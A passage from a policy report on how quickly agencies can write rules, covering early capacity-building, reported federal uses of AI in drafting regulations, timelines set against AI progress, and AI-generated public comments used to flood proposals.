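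Winter and Bullock acknowledge that skipping public comment reduces democratic input, and they would limit what Congress delegates and have elected officials supervise the agency. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to punish its opponents. They are confident that agencies update definitions faster than legislatures, but this is questionable because California may be able to change its thresholds within a year. Their argument for building capacity early doesn't depend on that claim. In GAO's case studies, agencies spent an average of 2.6 years on a rule before proposing it, and much of that work was gathering information that a prepared agency would already have.

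### Using AI to write rules

Agencies have begun to use AI in rulemaking. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting office, had built a tool to identify which of about 200,000 federal regulations were no longer required by law. The housing department had used it to make decisions on more than 1,000 regulatory sections in under two weeks, but an employee said the tool sometimes misread the law. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. Neither report shows that AI got a finished rule published sooner.

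AI could plausibly save a lot of time on drafting, sorting comments and running the many scenarios in a cost-benefit analysis. It can't shorten the comment period or the wait before a major rule takes effect, and it doesn't settle disagreements inside the White House. A rule might take 30 months from the start of work to publication, including 60 days for comments and two 90-day White House reviews. The comment period and reviews take about 8 months in total. If AI halved the other 22 months, the rule would still take 19 months. At METR's recent doubling time, the length of tasks that AI models can finish would grow about 22-fold in those 19 months.

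Faster drafting could also create legal problems, because a court could strike down a rule over an invented citation or a misread study. Officials would have to check the draft carefully, which would use up some of the time saved.

The public can use AI too. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on an Idaho Medicaid proposal, more than half of the total, and people he tested could not reliably tell them from human ones. An agency has to weigh arguments rather than count supporters, so fake comments don't gain weight from their number alone. But it must answer every significant point, including those written by AI. A developer that wanted to delay a new threshold could have its models write hundreds of distinct technical objections. AI tools could sort these within hours, but officials would still have to decide which were right.
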